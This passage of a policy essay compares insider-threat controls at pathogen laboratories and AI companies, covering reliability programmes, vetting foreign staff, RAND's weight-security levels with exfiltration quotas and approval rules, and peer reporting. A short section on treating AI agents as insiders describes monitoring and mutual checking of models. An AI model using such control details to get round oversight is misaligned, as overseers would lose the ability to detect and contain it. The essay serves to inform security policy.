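Military laboratories have less choice. In the 2011 presentation *Personnel Reliability Program*, Edwin, the official responsible for select agents at Ivins's former institute, describes how the Army adapted its biological programme from earlier ones for nuclear and chemical weapons. The rules now apply across the armed forces, and the Army coordinates them. The Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2020) requires everyone with unescorted access to Tier 1 agents to pass both the SRA and a biological personnel reliability programme.

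A certifying official runs the process. The official interviews each candidate, reads the available personnel records and confirms with the supervisor that the candidate can do the job. The candidate must be eligible for a "secret" security clearance and must take a drug test. A medical officer then gives an opinion on the candidate's health and mental stability. After a second interview, the candidate signs an agreement to follow the rules. The laboratory's Responsible Official must also agree before a certified candidate gets access. In overseas laboratories, where a local national may fill such a post, the US embassy does the vetting.

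A reviewing official, usually the laboratory's commander or director, oversees the certifying official and can overturn decisions that were unfair, inconsistent or wrong. This gives a scientist who is refused certification some protection against a hostile certifying official, but less against a hostile commander.

Certified staff face random drug tests, repeat security investigations and regular observation. They must tell the medical officer about any medical evaluation, treatment or medication, in line with their service's guidance. They must also report anything that might affect their own reliability or a certified colleague's, and failing to report a concern about a colleague can count against them.

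The grounds for removal are a positive drug test, the loss of clearance eligibility, a medical or mental condition that harms performance, a failure to report a relevant problem, or the certifying official's judgement alone that the person is unreliable. An official who receives such information must suspend the person at once and investigate afterwards. The person receives written reasons within 15 working days and then has 10 working days to reply.

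The three layers would respond differently to a technician's first arrest for drink-driving. The FBI's analysts would receive a notice, but a minor offence would not make her a restricted person. A university with Tier 1 agents might hear of it from her or from a records check, and would ask whether it was part of a pattern and whether she had admitted it. In a military laboratory, the certifying official would probably suspend her from work with the agents before asking the same questions.

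The military rules have also moved towards judgement. The Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins (BSAT)* (2016) required automatic refusal of anyone who had abused drugs in the five years before the first interview or trafficked them in the previous 15. The 2020 edition, which replaced it, instead refers to the government's general guidelines for security clearances and calls for a judgement on whether a condition will affect the person's work. A scientist with an old problem may get a fairer hearing, though two certifying officials could now treat the same history differently.

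The best argument for this programme is that it addresses the failure at Fort Detrick, where psychiatrists, managers and friends each knew part of Ivins's story. One official is now responsible for collecting what doctors, supervisors, security staff and colleagues know. A certified colleague who received emails about paranoid and delusional thoughts would have to pass them on, and the certifying official could consider them alongside the medical opinion.

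The programme might not have stopped Ivins. The Army began writing such rules in response to the letters, and the Pentagon had issued a directive on safeguarding select agents by February 2004. Ivins therefore probably worked under an early version of the rules for part of the time before he lost access to anthrax. The current rules are more detailed, but they still depend on employees to report any treatment they receive and on someone to follow up on their answers.

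### Medical records and the fear of asking for help

The behavioural panel that studied Ivins wanted investigators to see more of employees' medical records. It also wanted opinions on fitness for duty to come from clinicians who are not treating the employee. A treating psychiatrist wants to keep a patient's trust and may hesitate to end the patient's career.

Ivins had already signed waivers, but nobody used them. A new consent form would therefore achieve little unless an investigator also had to collect the records, press clinicians for full answers and compare those answers with what the employee had said.

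Laboratories have since followed the panel's advice only partly. Civilian laboratories do not have to examine anyone's psychiatric history. To get records from a doctor or hospital, they generally need the employee's specific written authorisation under US health privacy law. Military laboratories come closer to what the panel wanted, because a medical officer evaluates each candidate and advises the certifying official.

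The usual objection to opening medical records is that staff will stop seeking treatment. A scientist who feels depressed may avoid seeing a doctor because she could lose the work she trained for if a diagnosis is recorded. The military rules strengthen this incentive. Staff must report any treatment and can be removed for hiding it, so the only way to keep a problem private without breaking the rules on treatment is not to get treated. They must also report conditions that affect their reliability, but an untreated person can more easily tell herself that nothing is wrong. If enough people avoid treatment for these reasons, more of the laboratory's staff will be ill, and the laboratory will know less about their health.

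The evidence from Ivins's history is mixed. Fear for his job did not keep him from getting treatment, but he left it off his medical forms. Neither fact shows how he would have behaved under stricter rules. The objection is plausible, but one case cannot show how often it holds.

Some details of the military system could reduce the fear. Staff report treatment to the medical officer rather than to their boss, and the medical officer can recommend a temporary restriction for a short-term problem without questioning the person's reliability. If a victim of sexual assault wants the assault to stay confidential, the medical officer may tell the certifying official that something is affecting the person's reliability but must not reveal what happened. Laboratories could treat psychiatric care the same way and pass on only the conclusion about fitness. The certifying official would then have less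 information and would have to trust the medical officer's judgement of whether the person is dangerous. Several clinicians got that judgement wrong in Ivins's case.

### Foreign staff at AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of the SRA for employees who can copy a model's weights. Export control is the most directly relevant law on who may work with a powerful model, and it restricts access based on nationality rather than character.

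Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Chipmakers, aerospace firms and research universities have been subject to the rule for decades, but it became urgent for AI companies in June 2026. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an opinion article, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

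The order did not accuse any employee of wrongdoing, but it made it uncertain whether foreign researchers could keep working at the leading companies. The Information, cited in the article, reported that officials had earlier discussed barring them from the most advanced models and dropped the idea after the industry objected. In early June, a presidential memorandum had directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by helping to vet staff. Within about a week, the government had made some employees unable to do their jobs, regardless of what vetting might have found.

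A ban would affect a large part of the workforce. Just Security quotes an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. AI companies do not publish their own figures.

### Vetting by nationality or by role

A nationality rule has some logic, because a foreign government can put pressure on its own citizens, particularly those with family at home. A company can also apply such a rule quickly, without investigating anyone's private life. Supporters of a ban may well cite the Saudi engineer charged over the recording device at OpenAI, although prosecutors had not alleged that any foreign state was behind him.

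But such a rule treats thousands of people as threats because of their nationality and ignores everyone else. It would not have affected Ivins, who worked for his own country's army. It could also push researchers to move to China, which actively recruits them, and they would take with them the knowledge the rule was meant to protect.

Just Security proposes vetting by role instead, with stricter checks for roles that could do more harm. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.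 Companies could borrow the criteria from the government guidelines that military laboratories now use.

The article also recommends recording what employees ask the company's internal models and what the models answer. In most industries, a log of who opened which file is enough to trace a leak of controlled information, but an AI model can produce such information without anyone opening a file. If somebody reads them, records of these exchanges would help detect an insider who asks an unrestricted model dangerous questions.

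State law makes some of this harder. Many leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works for an organisation that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could hold the sensitive material and give companies only a recommendation. That would keep sources secret, but an employee who lost access because of a false report might never learn what it said, and the company could not assess the report either. Military laboratories, by comparison, must give a suspended scientist written reasons.

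Nationality still matters when staff are vetted by role. A researcher whose parents live in Shanghai will have more foreign contacts to explain than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio, even if both answer the same questions. The pathogen rules also mix vetting by role with vetting by nationality. Everyone with access goes through the SRA, and a Chinese citizen with a valid visa can pass it, because the outright bar covers only countries listed as sponsors of terrorism. But the extra alerts from Homeland Security apply to everyone born abroad, including naturalized US citizens.

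Just Security's plan would not resolve the hardest cases. Some export rules let companies share controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. A company must apply for a licence for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. For technical data on weapons, the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals altogether. Just Security concludes that companies may have to exclude them from some tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Some of a company's most capable researchers would then be unable to examine the results that matter most for public safety or notice if the company had misread them.

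## The case for limiting what any one insider can do

Vetting depends on predicting what a person will do. Supporters of access limits think such predictions are too unreliable when a single wrong one could be catastrophic. They would rather arrange the work so that no employee acting alone can do the worst damage.

Some vetting specialists share these doubts. Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer write in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that practitioners still struggle to identify reliable signs that someone is becoming a threat. Traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk, and most known insiders turned to harmful acts after joining.

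A well-meaning employee can also be dangerous. RAND points out that a foreign spy need not reveal who he is. He could pose as a campaigner and persuade an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast that copying some files will help to slow it down. The engineer might pass every background check and believe she was doing good. RAND's experts estimated that a well-resourced criminal or industrial espionage group had a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding with bribery or persuasion against any given organisation. For the most capable states, they put it above 80 per cent. These figures are rough averages of the experts' opinions.

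RAND does not reject vetting. It cites a US defence study of employees convicted of taking information, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. That is a good reason to watch for warning signs, but in most cases nobody seems to have noticed any.

### How the measures work

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access, which leaves fewer people for an outsider to bribe, threaten or fool. Access tends to build up because employees change jobs and keep their old permissions, a problem known as privilege creep. One remedy is to make every permission expire unless a manager renews it.

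Another way to limit insiders is to require two people to be present for sensitive work. This would have prevented the nights Ivins spent alone in the laboratory, which investigators treated as evidence against him. But the second person has to understand what the first is doing. A guard watching a microbiologist move clear liquid between tubes could not tell which transfer was a theft, and even a trained colleague might not notice someone stealing a few drops. The rule also requires two qualified people for one person's job, so a small laboratory may have to give more people access in order to follow it.

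Approval by several people works in a similar way but applies to a particular action. An engineer who wants to copy a model's weights, or change the code that protects them, must wait until others agree. RAND warns that the system must have no shortcut, such as a command that forces a change through without that approval.

An organisation can also divide knowledge, as OpenAI does with its information tenting, so that few people see a whole project. A thief then needs help from other teams or has to work out the missing parts.

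Finally, records can show who did what. RAND recommends keeping logs that nobody can edit and telling staff about them, because people who expect to be caught may not try. Records do not stop a determined attacker, though. In the anthrax investigation, the entry records became important only after five people had died.

### Counting uranium, bacteria and files

A nuclear plant can look for theft by checking its uranium stock against its records. If a store began the month with 400 kilograms, received 50 and shipped 30, it should hold 420 at the end. If the scales show 412, somebody has to explain the missing eight. This works because uranium does not multiply, so a thief who needs several kilograms has to remove several kilograms. The method is imperfect because scales have errors, material sticks in pipes, and a patient thief might take amounts too small to notice.

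The same bookkeeping does not work for organisms that grow. A single bacterium that divided every hour would have nearly 17 million descendants after a day. A thief could also let the laboratory's culture grow back to its original volume.

Laboratories still need inventories, which show what strains they hold, where each strain is kept and who is responsible for it. Such records helped lead the anthrax investigators to Ivins's flask. But measuring the stock will not reveal a theft, so to prevent one, a laboratory has to control who can reach the stock.

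Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, and the copy works just as well. In this respect, weights are even harder to account for than pathogens. But a copy has to pass through a computer, which can record and limit what leaves. An AI company can therefore track copies and outgoing data, much as a nuclear plant tracks kilograms of nuclear material.

RAND suggests, for example, that researchers who run their own code on the weights could each have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to steal a one-terabyte model. A thief might not need all of it, because compressed versions of models still work fairly well and even part of a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's full size. Stealing a tenth would still take more than eight years, by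 which time the model would probably be obsolete.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers a system should be able to withstand. Each level adds measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff can reach the weights, and a log records which account did so and when |
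| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, nobody can edit the log, and the company prevents or searches for stray copies; the level does not aim to stop insiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Strict caps on who has access, two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and repeated screening |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | No person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval, and code changes wait at least 24 hours so that others can block them |
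| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone, even with authorisation, and armed guards protect the area |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits its output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly, in a room whose computers have no outside connections. At most 20 could make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. These caps do not apply to people who only type questions to the model and read its answers, as customers do.

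This scheme uses both vetting and access limits. At SL3, everyone has a background check, and staff with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. At SL4, people with direct access also join a programme like the US nuclear personnel reliability programme. SL5 is the strictest level, but RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve it and that companies would probably need government help to do so.

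The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

### Where AI companies stood in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is an outside observer's judgement, not an audit result. If it is right, the companies have reasonable defences against a disgruntled engineer but not against one working for a capable foreign intelligence service.

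According to the article, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes one SL4 measure, under which the company's computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave, but it does this through its network, while SL4 requires the hardware to enforce the limit. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets security goals for roughly the following year, and the article describes a clear gap between those goals and the company's current position.

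OpenAI has published less. Its Preparedness Framework says that models that have reached "Critical" capability, or are heading for it, need extra safeguards during development, even if the company never releases them. The article finds the details of those safeguards vague or missing. The article also gives no figures for how many people at either company can copy the weights, so it is hard to tell whether the companies meet the caps RAND recommends for SL3.

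Some internal models need more protection than the ones companies sell. They include the unrestricted versions used in tests and models that researchers train to deceive or cheat in order to study such behaviour. A small team may use one of these models without anyone assessing how dangerous it would be if stolen. The article recommends that companies list all their internal models and protect the riskiest ones first, well enough to withstand leading state hackers. This would also let a company try out strict rules on a few projects before applying them to everyone.

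### The Google and Mythos cases

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing AI trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

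Ding took designs for Google's AI chips, for the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and for a network card that links them. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Dividing knowledge more strictly among employees might have kept some of these documents from him, although it is not clear how many he needed for his job. Limits on copying model weights would have made no difference, because he was convicted of taking documents about how to build and run the machines.

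This kind of know-how is harder to secure because people can leak it in conversation, which a quota on outgoing data can't prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt RAND's levels to this problem and identify 44 ways such knowledge could leak.

The second case involved access through a contractor. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), which relays the story, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from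 leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access had gone beyond those systems. The group could use the model, but the reports do not suggest that anyone copied its weights.

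Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. "It was bound to happen," he said. Limiting the number of organisations does little if each one can give hundreds of people access. RAND's SL3 would require any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the AI company.

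These two cases show that people inside leading AI companies and their contractors can get round existing controls without copying the weights. Neither case was catastrophic misuse. Ding stole technology for commercial gain and to benefit China, and Bloomberg reported that the forum group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

### AI agents as insiders

Some researchers want organisations to apply similar limits to AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks with little supervision. Pistillo and colleagues, who would count models with access to government secrets as insiders, recommend testing a model in realistic conditions before giving it access, monitoring it continuously, and setting out in advance what behaviour would end its access. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check one another's work, much as colleagues do. Meserole (2026), who heads an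 industry group representing leading AI developers, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that, for riskier uses, no single agent should be able to read private data, take in untrusted material and also communicate with the outside world. An agent limited in this way could do less harm if an attacker took control of it, but it would also be less useful.

### Collusion and waived rules

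Insiders can work together to get around limits on what any one of them can do, but a laboratory is less likely to employ two would-be attackers than one. Suppose that one in 10,000 qualified people would attempt a catastrophic attack, and that a laboratory gives 100 people access. The chance that it employs at least one such person is about one in 100, and the chance that it employs at least two is about one in 20,000.

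That calculation assumes that the two people turn bad independently, which may be wrong. A foreign agency could recruit both, or one could persuade the other. A tired colleague who approves everything is also almost as helpful to an attacker as an accomplice. Still, an insider who has to recruit a colleague risks being reported, which may deter some attempts.

Collusion would also weaken RAND's data quotas. SL3 allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights, each with a quota of one gigabyte a month. Together they could take a one-terabyte model in ten months, or a usable tenth of it in one. A conspiracy that large is unlikely, but a hacker who took over their accounts could do the same. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the model's size each year. This would prevent such a theft but leave each researcher with only about eight megabytes a month, which could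 make ordinary work very difficult.

Leaders can also waive the rules, for instance to meet a release date. At SL4, RAND would let the security team veto decisions about products and working conditions, a power it calls "unreasonable". If staff suspected illegitimate access involving a senior official, they would also have instructions for reporting it to an outside body such as the FBI. But the security team would still work for the executives it had to refuse, and stopping a leader who wants to misuse a model may take a whistleblower.

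### Slower research and fewer witnesses

Access limits slow research down. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do, and even at SL3 a security review may delay sensitive work. Researchers may then look for ways around the rules. Martin and Mercer warn that access controls always have gaps and that a determined insider can usually get past them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* advises companies to ask staff regularly how stricter security would affect their work, and to use the answers when designing the controls.

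The harm to safety research may be more serious. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly to find dangerous tendencies that its answers do not reveal. Much of their software needs full access to the weights, so it does not fit RAND's SL3 rules. They could do some of this work in an isolated room, but RAND acknowledges that this costs more and is hard to expand. A strict limit could therefore keep out some of the people best able to discover that a model is unsafe.

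Companies can reduce this problem by letting more employees examine a model than copy it. Hundreds could test its behaviour through a controlled interface while only 20 could make a copy. Pathogen laboratories can similarly let many scientists read a project's plans and results but only a few open the pathogen freezer.

Dividing knowledge can keep people from noticing danger, because an engineer who sees only her own part of a project may not realise that the whole is unsafe. But some results are hazardous in themselves, such as those showing how to make a virus more contagious, and anyone who understands such an experiment well enough to warn about it may also be able to repeat it.

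## The case for relying on colleagues and laboratory leaders

Strict access limits leave each researcher with fewer colleagues who understand her work. Many biologists would rather rely on close-knit laboratories, where a good director knows the staff well enough to notice when someone is in trouble. Two US reports made this case in 2009, soon after the FBI named Ivins, when officials were considering whether everyone who handled select agents should go through a formal reliability programme like the Army's.

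### Two reports against a national programme

The first report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. The board wanted to keep and strengthen the FBI check but called a national reliability programme "unnecessary at this time".

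Its first argument was that such programmes lacked evidence. The board listed six qualities it would want in anyone working with select agents: no serious convictions, no terrorist ties, no history of professional misconduct, emotional stability, a good attitude to safety and security rules, and no vulnerability to coercion. Some of these proved very hard to measure objectively, and the board found no objective way to turn assessment results into a decision about someone's reliability. A credit check might show that a graduate student has heavy debts and a professor has none, but the difference probably reflects their ages more than their loyalty. Psychological tests could often detect major mental illness, but the board thought that identifying malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult".

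The board's second argument was that a reliability programme could do harm. Such programmes grew up in weapons research that was secret from the start, whereas almost all research on select agents is unclassified and much of it takes place in universities. The board feared that talented young scientists would choose fields with fewer rules and that some research would move abroad. It also feared that those who stayed might become isolated from other scientists, which could make an insider attack more likely. The board did not explain why, but an isolated researcher presumably has fewer colleagues who know him well enough to notice a change. At a public meeting of nearly 200 people in April 2009, some participants said that restrictive programmes had already made it harder for their laboratories to recruit.

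The board preferred what it called engaged leadership, in which laboratory heads would get to know their staff, speak to applicants' former employers instead of relying on reference letters, and tell everyone at the outset where to report concerns about a senior scientist.

The evidence for engaged leadership was no better than the evidence for formal programmes. The board rejected formal programmes because nobody had shown that they identified dangerous insiders, but it favoured engaged leadership mainly because the people it consulted kept recommending it. Many of those people came from institutions that would have had to run a formal programme. The board also had no briefing on what the anthrax investigation had revealed about Ivins's reliability, so it did not consider the best-documented case of a laboratory missing warning signs.

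The board was somewhat reassured that fewer than 1 per cent of applicants failed the FBI check, taking this as a sign that employers were already screening out unsuitable people. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports 192 refusals out of 31,349 applications, but notes that the low number could mean either that employers filter well or that the check lets risky people through. Of 58 appeals, 22 succeeded. Because an appeal could only correct factual errors, more than a third of the people who appealed had apparently been refused by mistake.

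The committee wanted to keep the FBI check but add an appeal process that could consider the circumstances of an old offence. It also warned that screening can make an organisation complacent. For example, a shop that starts testing job applicants for honesty and then removes its cameras may have more theft. The committee therefore expected the most from what managers and colleagues do after someone is hired.

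In 2012 the government followed both reports' advice to apply the strictest rules only to the riskiest select agents, which it placed in a new Tier 1 group. But it also made suitability assessments and peer reporting compulsory for Tier 1 laboratories, whereas NSABB would have let each institution decide whether it needed a formal programme.

### From an idea to an attack

Colleagues can stop an attacker only if he shows some sign of what he intends. The National Research Council's committee drew on research into espionage, fraud, terrorism and violence in workplaces and schools, and concluded that few attacks are truly spontaneous. Most attackers move from an idea to an act over time and give signals along the way, often even when one would expect them to hide their intentions. Untrained colleagues are likely to miss these signals, so the committee proposed that laboratories include a short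 session on warning signs, and how to report them, as part of the safety training they already gave.

A supervisor can act on such signs without deciding whether anyone is a threat. NSABB pointed out that most worrying behaviour has a temporary personal cause, such as a divorce or a death in the family. If a technician becomes withdrawn and careless, her supervisor can ask what is wrong, offer counselling and give her duties away from the pathogens for a month. This helps her if she is grieving, and it also keeps her away from the pathogens and talking to someone if she is planning revenge. The National Research Council adds that companies commonly let people return to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment, so accepting help need not end a career.

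Good leaders can also remove some of the causes of insider threats. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, draw lessons for nuclear plants from security failures in many fields. They argue that disgruntled employees are much more likely to become threats and much less likely to report odd behaviour in others. They suggest answering complaints, praising good work and dealing with bullying bosses, all of which are fairly cheap.

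But some insiders give no warning. In 2004 robbers kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland and forced the managers to open a vault that took two people to open. The robbers escaped with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Colleagues would have had nothing to notice beforehand, because the managers had no reason to help until the robbers came to their homes.

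Other insiders know how to check whether they are under investigation. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Russia, did so by searching the bureau's database for his own name. A laboratory therefore has to keep reports about its staff where the people concerned cannot read them.

### The airline pilots' committees

Airlines also need to know when an employee is unfit for dangerous work, and pilots have good reason to hide it from their employer. The National Research Council describes how the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, dealt with this problem through Professional Standards Committees of trained volunteers.

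A co-pilot who thinks that stress has made his captain unsafe to fly can call the union committee instead of the airline, and one of its volunteers will talk to the captain. If talking is not enough, the committee can refer the captain to an outside mental health expert or to a second union team, whose volunteers have more training and also respond to crashes. The committee works in strict confidence and keeps no written records, and some airlines have agreed not to ask for its information. Managers support the arrangement because it saves them money.

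The co-pilot can raise a concern without the captain losing his job, and the captain hears it from someone outside management who knows the work. This fits the committee's wider finding that the best reporting systems are simple and easy to reach, gather the relevant facts, respond promptly and do not punish people for using them.

The pilots' system is better suited to distress than to malice. It deals with stress and personal conflict, and usually begins only when another pilot calls. Without written records, complaints about the same captain from different co-pilots several years apart might never be connected, much like the scattered warnings about Ivins.

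A pathogen laboratory could not promise as much secrecy, because its managers have legal duties and may face penalties for neglecting them. It could offer confidential help for ordinary stress and require staff to report threats or missing samples to the Responsible Official. But a worried colleague would then have to decide which kind of problem he had noticed. The National Research Council's committee asked whether people would still have enough trust to report safety problems if a report could start a criminal investigation, and it had no firm answer.

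### Why organisations ignore the signs

In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. His colleagues had seen plenty of warning signs. Over several years he had defended Osama bin Laden and justified suicide bombing to peers and supervisors, according to Bunn and Sagan, who rely on a study by Amy Zegart. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had also obtained emails between him and a foreign terrorist.

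Removing an officer was slow and laborious, and the Army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to move from Walter Reed, an Army hospital in Washington, to Fort Hood, so people at Walter Reed would soon be rid of him even if they did nothing. In the military, a poor performer is said to be "packaged for export" when he is given good reviews so that another unit will take him.

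The records that the Army passed from post to post then left out what Hasan's colleagues knew. Detailed files stayed at each post, and the Army destroyed them when an officer left. The evaluations it passed on consisted of yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and every one of Hasan's was positive. When the San Diego task force asked for an investigation, the Washington task force checked only these evaluations, and a junior official concluded that the emails were part of a research project. Nobody interviewed Hasan or his colleagues. Each task force also thought the other was following his later emails.

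Training Hasan's colleagues to spot warning signs would have done little good, because they had already seen them. They needed a quick way to report him and a reason to use it, and his next employer needed to know what they had seen.

The murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi shows a different kind of failure. In June 1984 her government attacked Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Death threats followed, and her security staff brought in extra guards to stop an attack from outside. Some officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of the compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed one community from her own house. On 31 October two Sikh guards, one a long-standing bodyguard and favourite of hers and the other new to the job, killed her.

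Bunn and Sagan blame an assumption that disloyalty happens in other organisations, and the "halo effect", a tendency to trust people because we like them. This is a problem for NSABB's view that laboratories should have more camaraderie and closer working relationships. A director who is fond of a colleague may notice sooner that something is wrong with him but be slower to believe that he is dangerous.

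The case is also hard for anyone who objects to judging people by group. Moving the Sikh guards would probably have kept these two men away from her, but it would also have meant treating every loyal Sikh guard as a suspect. Bunn and Sagan mention no warning sign in either man's own behaviour that could have let her remove only those two.

Staff may not report suspicious behaviour even when a rule requires them to. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, doing maintenance and carrying supplies. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Workers had to report such behaviour, but apparently none of the union members did. In 2010 Mobley was arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

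### How often colleagues notice and report

Bunn and Sagan cite a 2008 study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined cases of insiders sabotaging computer systems in important US industries. In 97 per cent of the cases, the saboteur's behaviour had worried supervisors or co-workers before the attack, but the organisation had ignored it. In 92 per cent, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer. Well over half of the saboteurs already had a reputation for being disgruntled.

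These figures support the idea that colleagues often notice something, but they make the signs look more useful than they are. The researchers started with known saboteurs and looked back, and people who know that a colleague wrecked a computer system will remember his bad temper. The figures also leave out employees who worried their colleagues just as much and never harmed anyone.

The defence study that RAND cites found a much lower figure, almost 40 per cent, for employees who took information. The two studies may have counted different things, but the gap would also make sense if saboteurs tend to be angry and thieves quiet. Someone planning to steal a pathogen would also have strong reason to stay quiet.

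Colleagues who notice a warning sign may not report it. Bunn and Sagan cite research for the US Defense Department that suggests people systematically underreport signs of a security problem. Two ombuds, officials who handle staff complaints confidentially, told the National Research Council's committee that before speaking up, staff consider how their organisation treats complaints in practice, not just in its rules. Staff also think about their supervisor, recent events at work and how much power they have. The ombuds concluded that no single policy would overcome all these barriers, though a well-publicised commitment to fairness might be a good start.

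More reports would not necessarily improve safety. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and hammered on the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium. They had set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. A manager who receives dozens of reports about moody colleagues could also tire of checking them.

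### The 2025 shutdown at Fort Detrick

A more recent case occurred at the Integrated Research Facility, a civilian laboratory at Fort Detrick, the Army base where Ivins worked. The facility belongs to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and studies viruses such as Ebola. In a May 2025 statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *Jay Bhattacharya Halts NIH Lab Operations Over Biocontainment Breach* (2025), the NIH director said that a contractor had quarrelled with a co-worker and then deliberately cut a hole in a biocontainment suit. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, told a Senate committee that the FBI was investigating and that a contractor may have been exposed to Ebola, according to Congresswoman Elfreth's office's *Elfreth Joins Maryland Delegation in Demanding Answers on Research Pause* (2025).

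News of the incident was slow to reach senior officials. A letter from Maryland lawmakers, published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), dates the incident to 10 March 2025. Bhattacharya said he learned of it only weeks later, and work at the facility stopped only on 29 April, seven weeks after the incident. An unnamed health department official told Fox News that the facility's director had not immediately reported it up the chain of command, which delayed the response. The director was put on leave, and the contractor lost the job.

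Other accounts suggest wider problems, but they come mostly from officials who blamed the previous administration. The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter sharply critical of NIAID's former leaders, reported that a new acting director of the institute uncovered the violations on his first day. It quoted an unnamed NIH official as saying that many of the problems had been known "for months if not years". It also reported that records of select agents had not matched the stock, although all the missing vials had apparently been accounted for.

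None of these officials explained who found the hole, or whether the co-worker or anyone else reported it. Colleagues may have told the director at once and the director delayed passing the report on, or they may have kept quiet too. If the official who spoke to Fox News was right, a laboratory leader was at least partly to blame for the delay. That would be a reason not to leave such problems to local managers, which is what many of the scientists consulted in 2009 wanted to do.

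The response also stopped all research at the facility because of what one contractor had allegedly done and how managers had handled it. In March 2026 WFMD, a local radio station, reported that the laboratory was still largely inactive. The lawmakers were still asking what the FBI had found and what had happened to the 168 people who worked there. Staff at other laboratories could conclude that they should report trouble early, but also that all of them might lose their work if someone makes a report.

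### Malice, prejudice and lost trust

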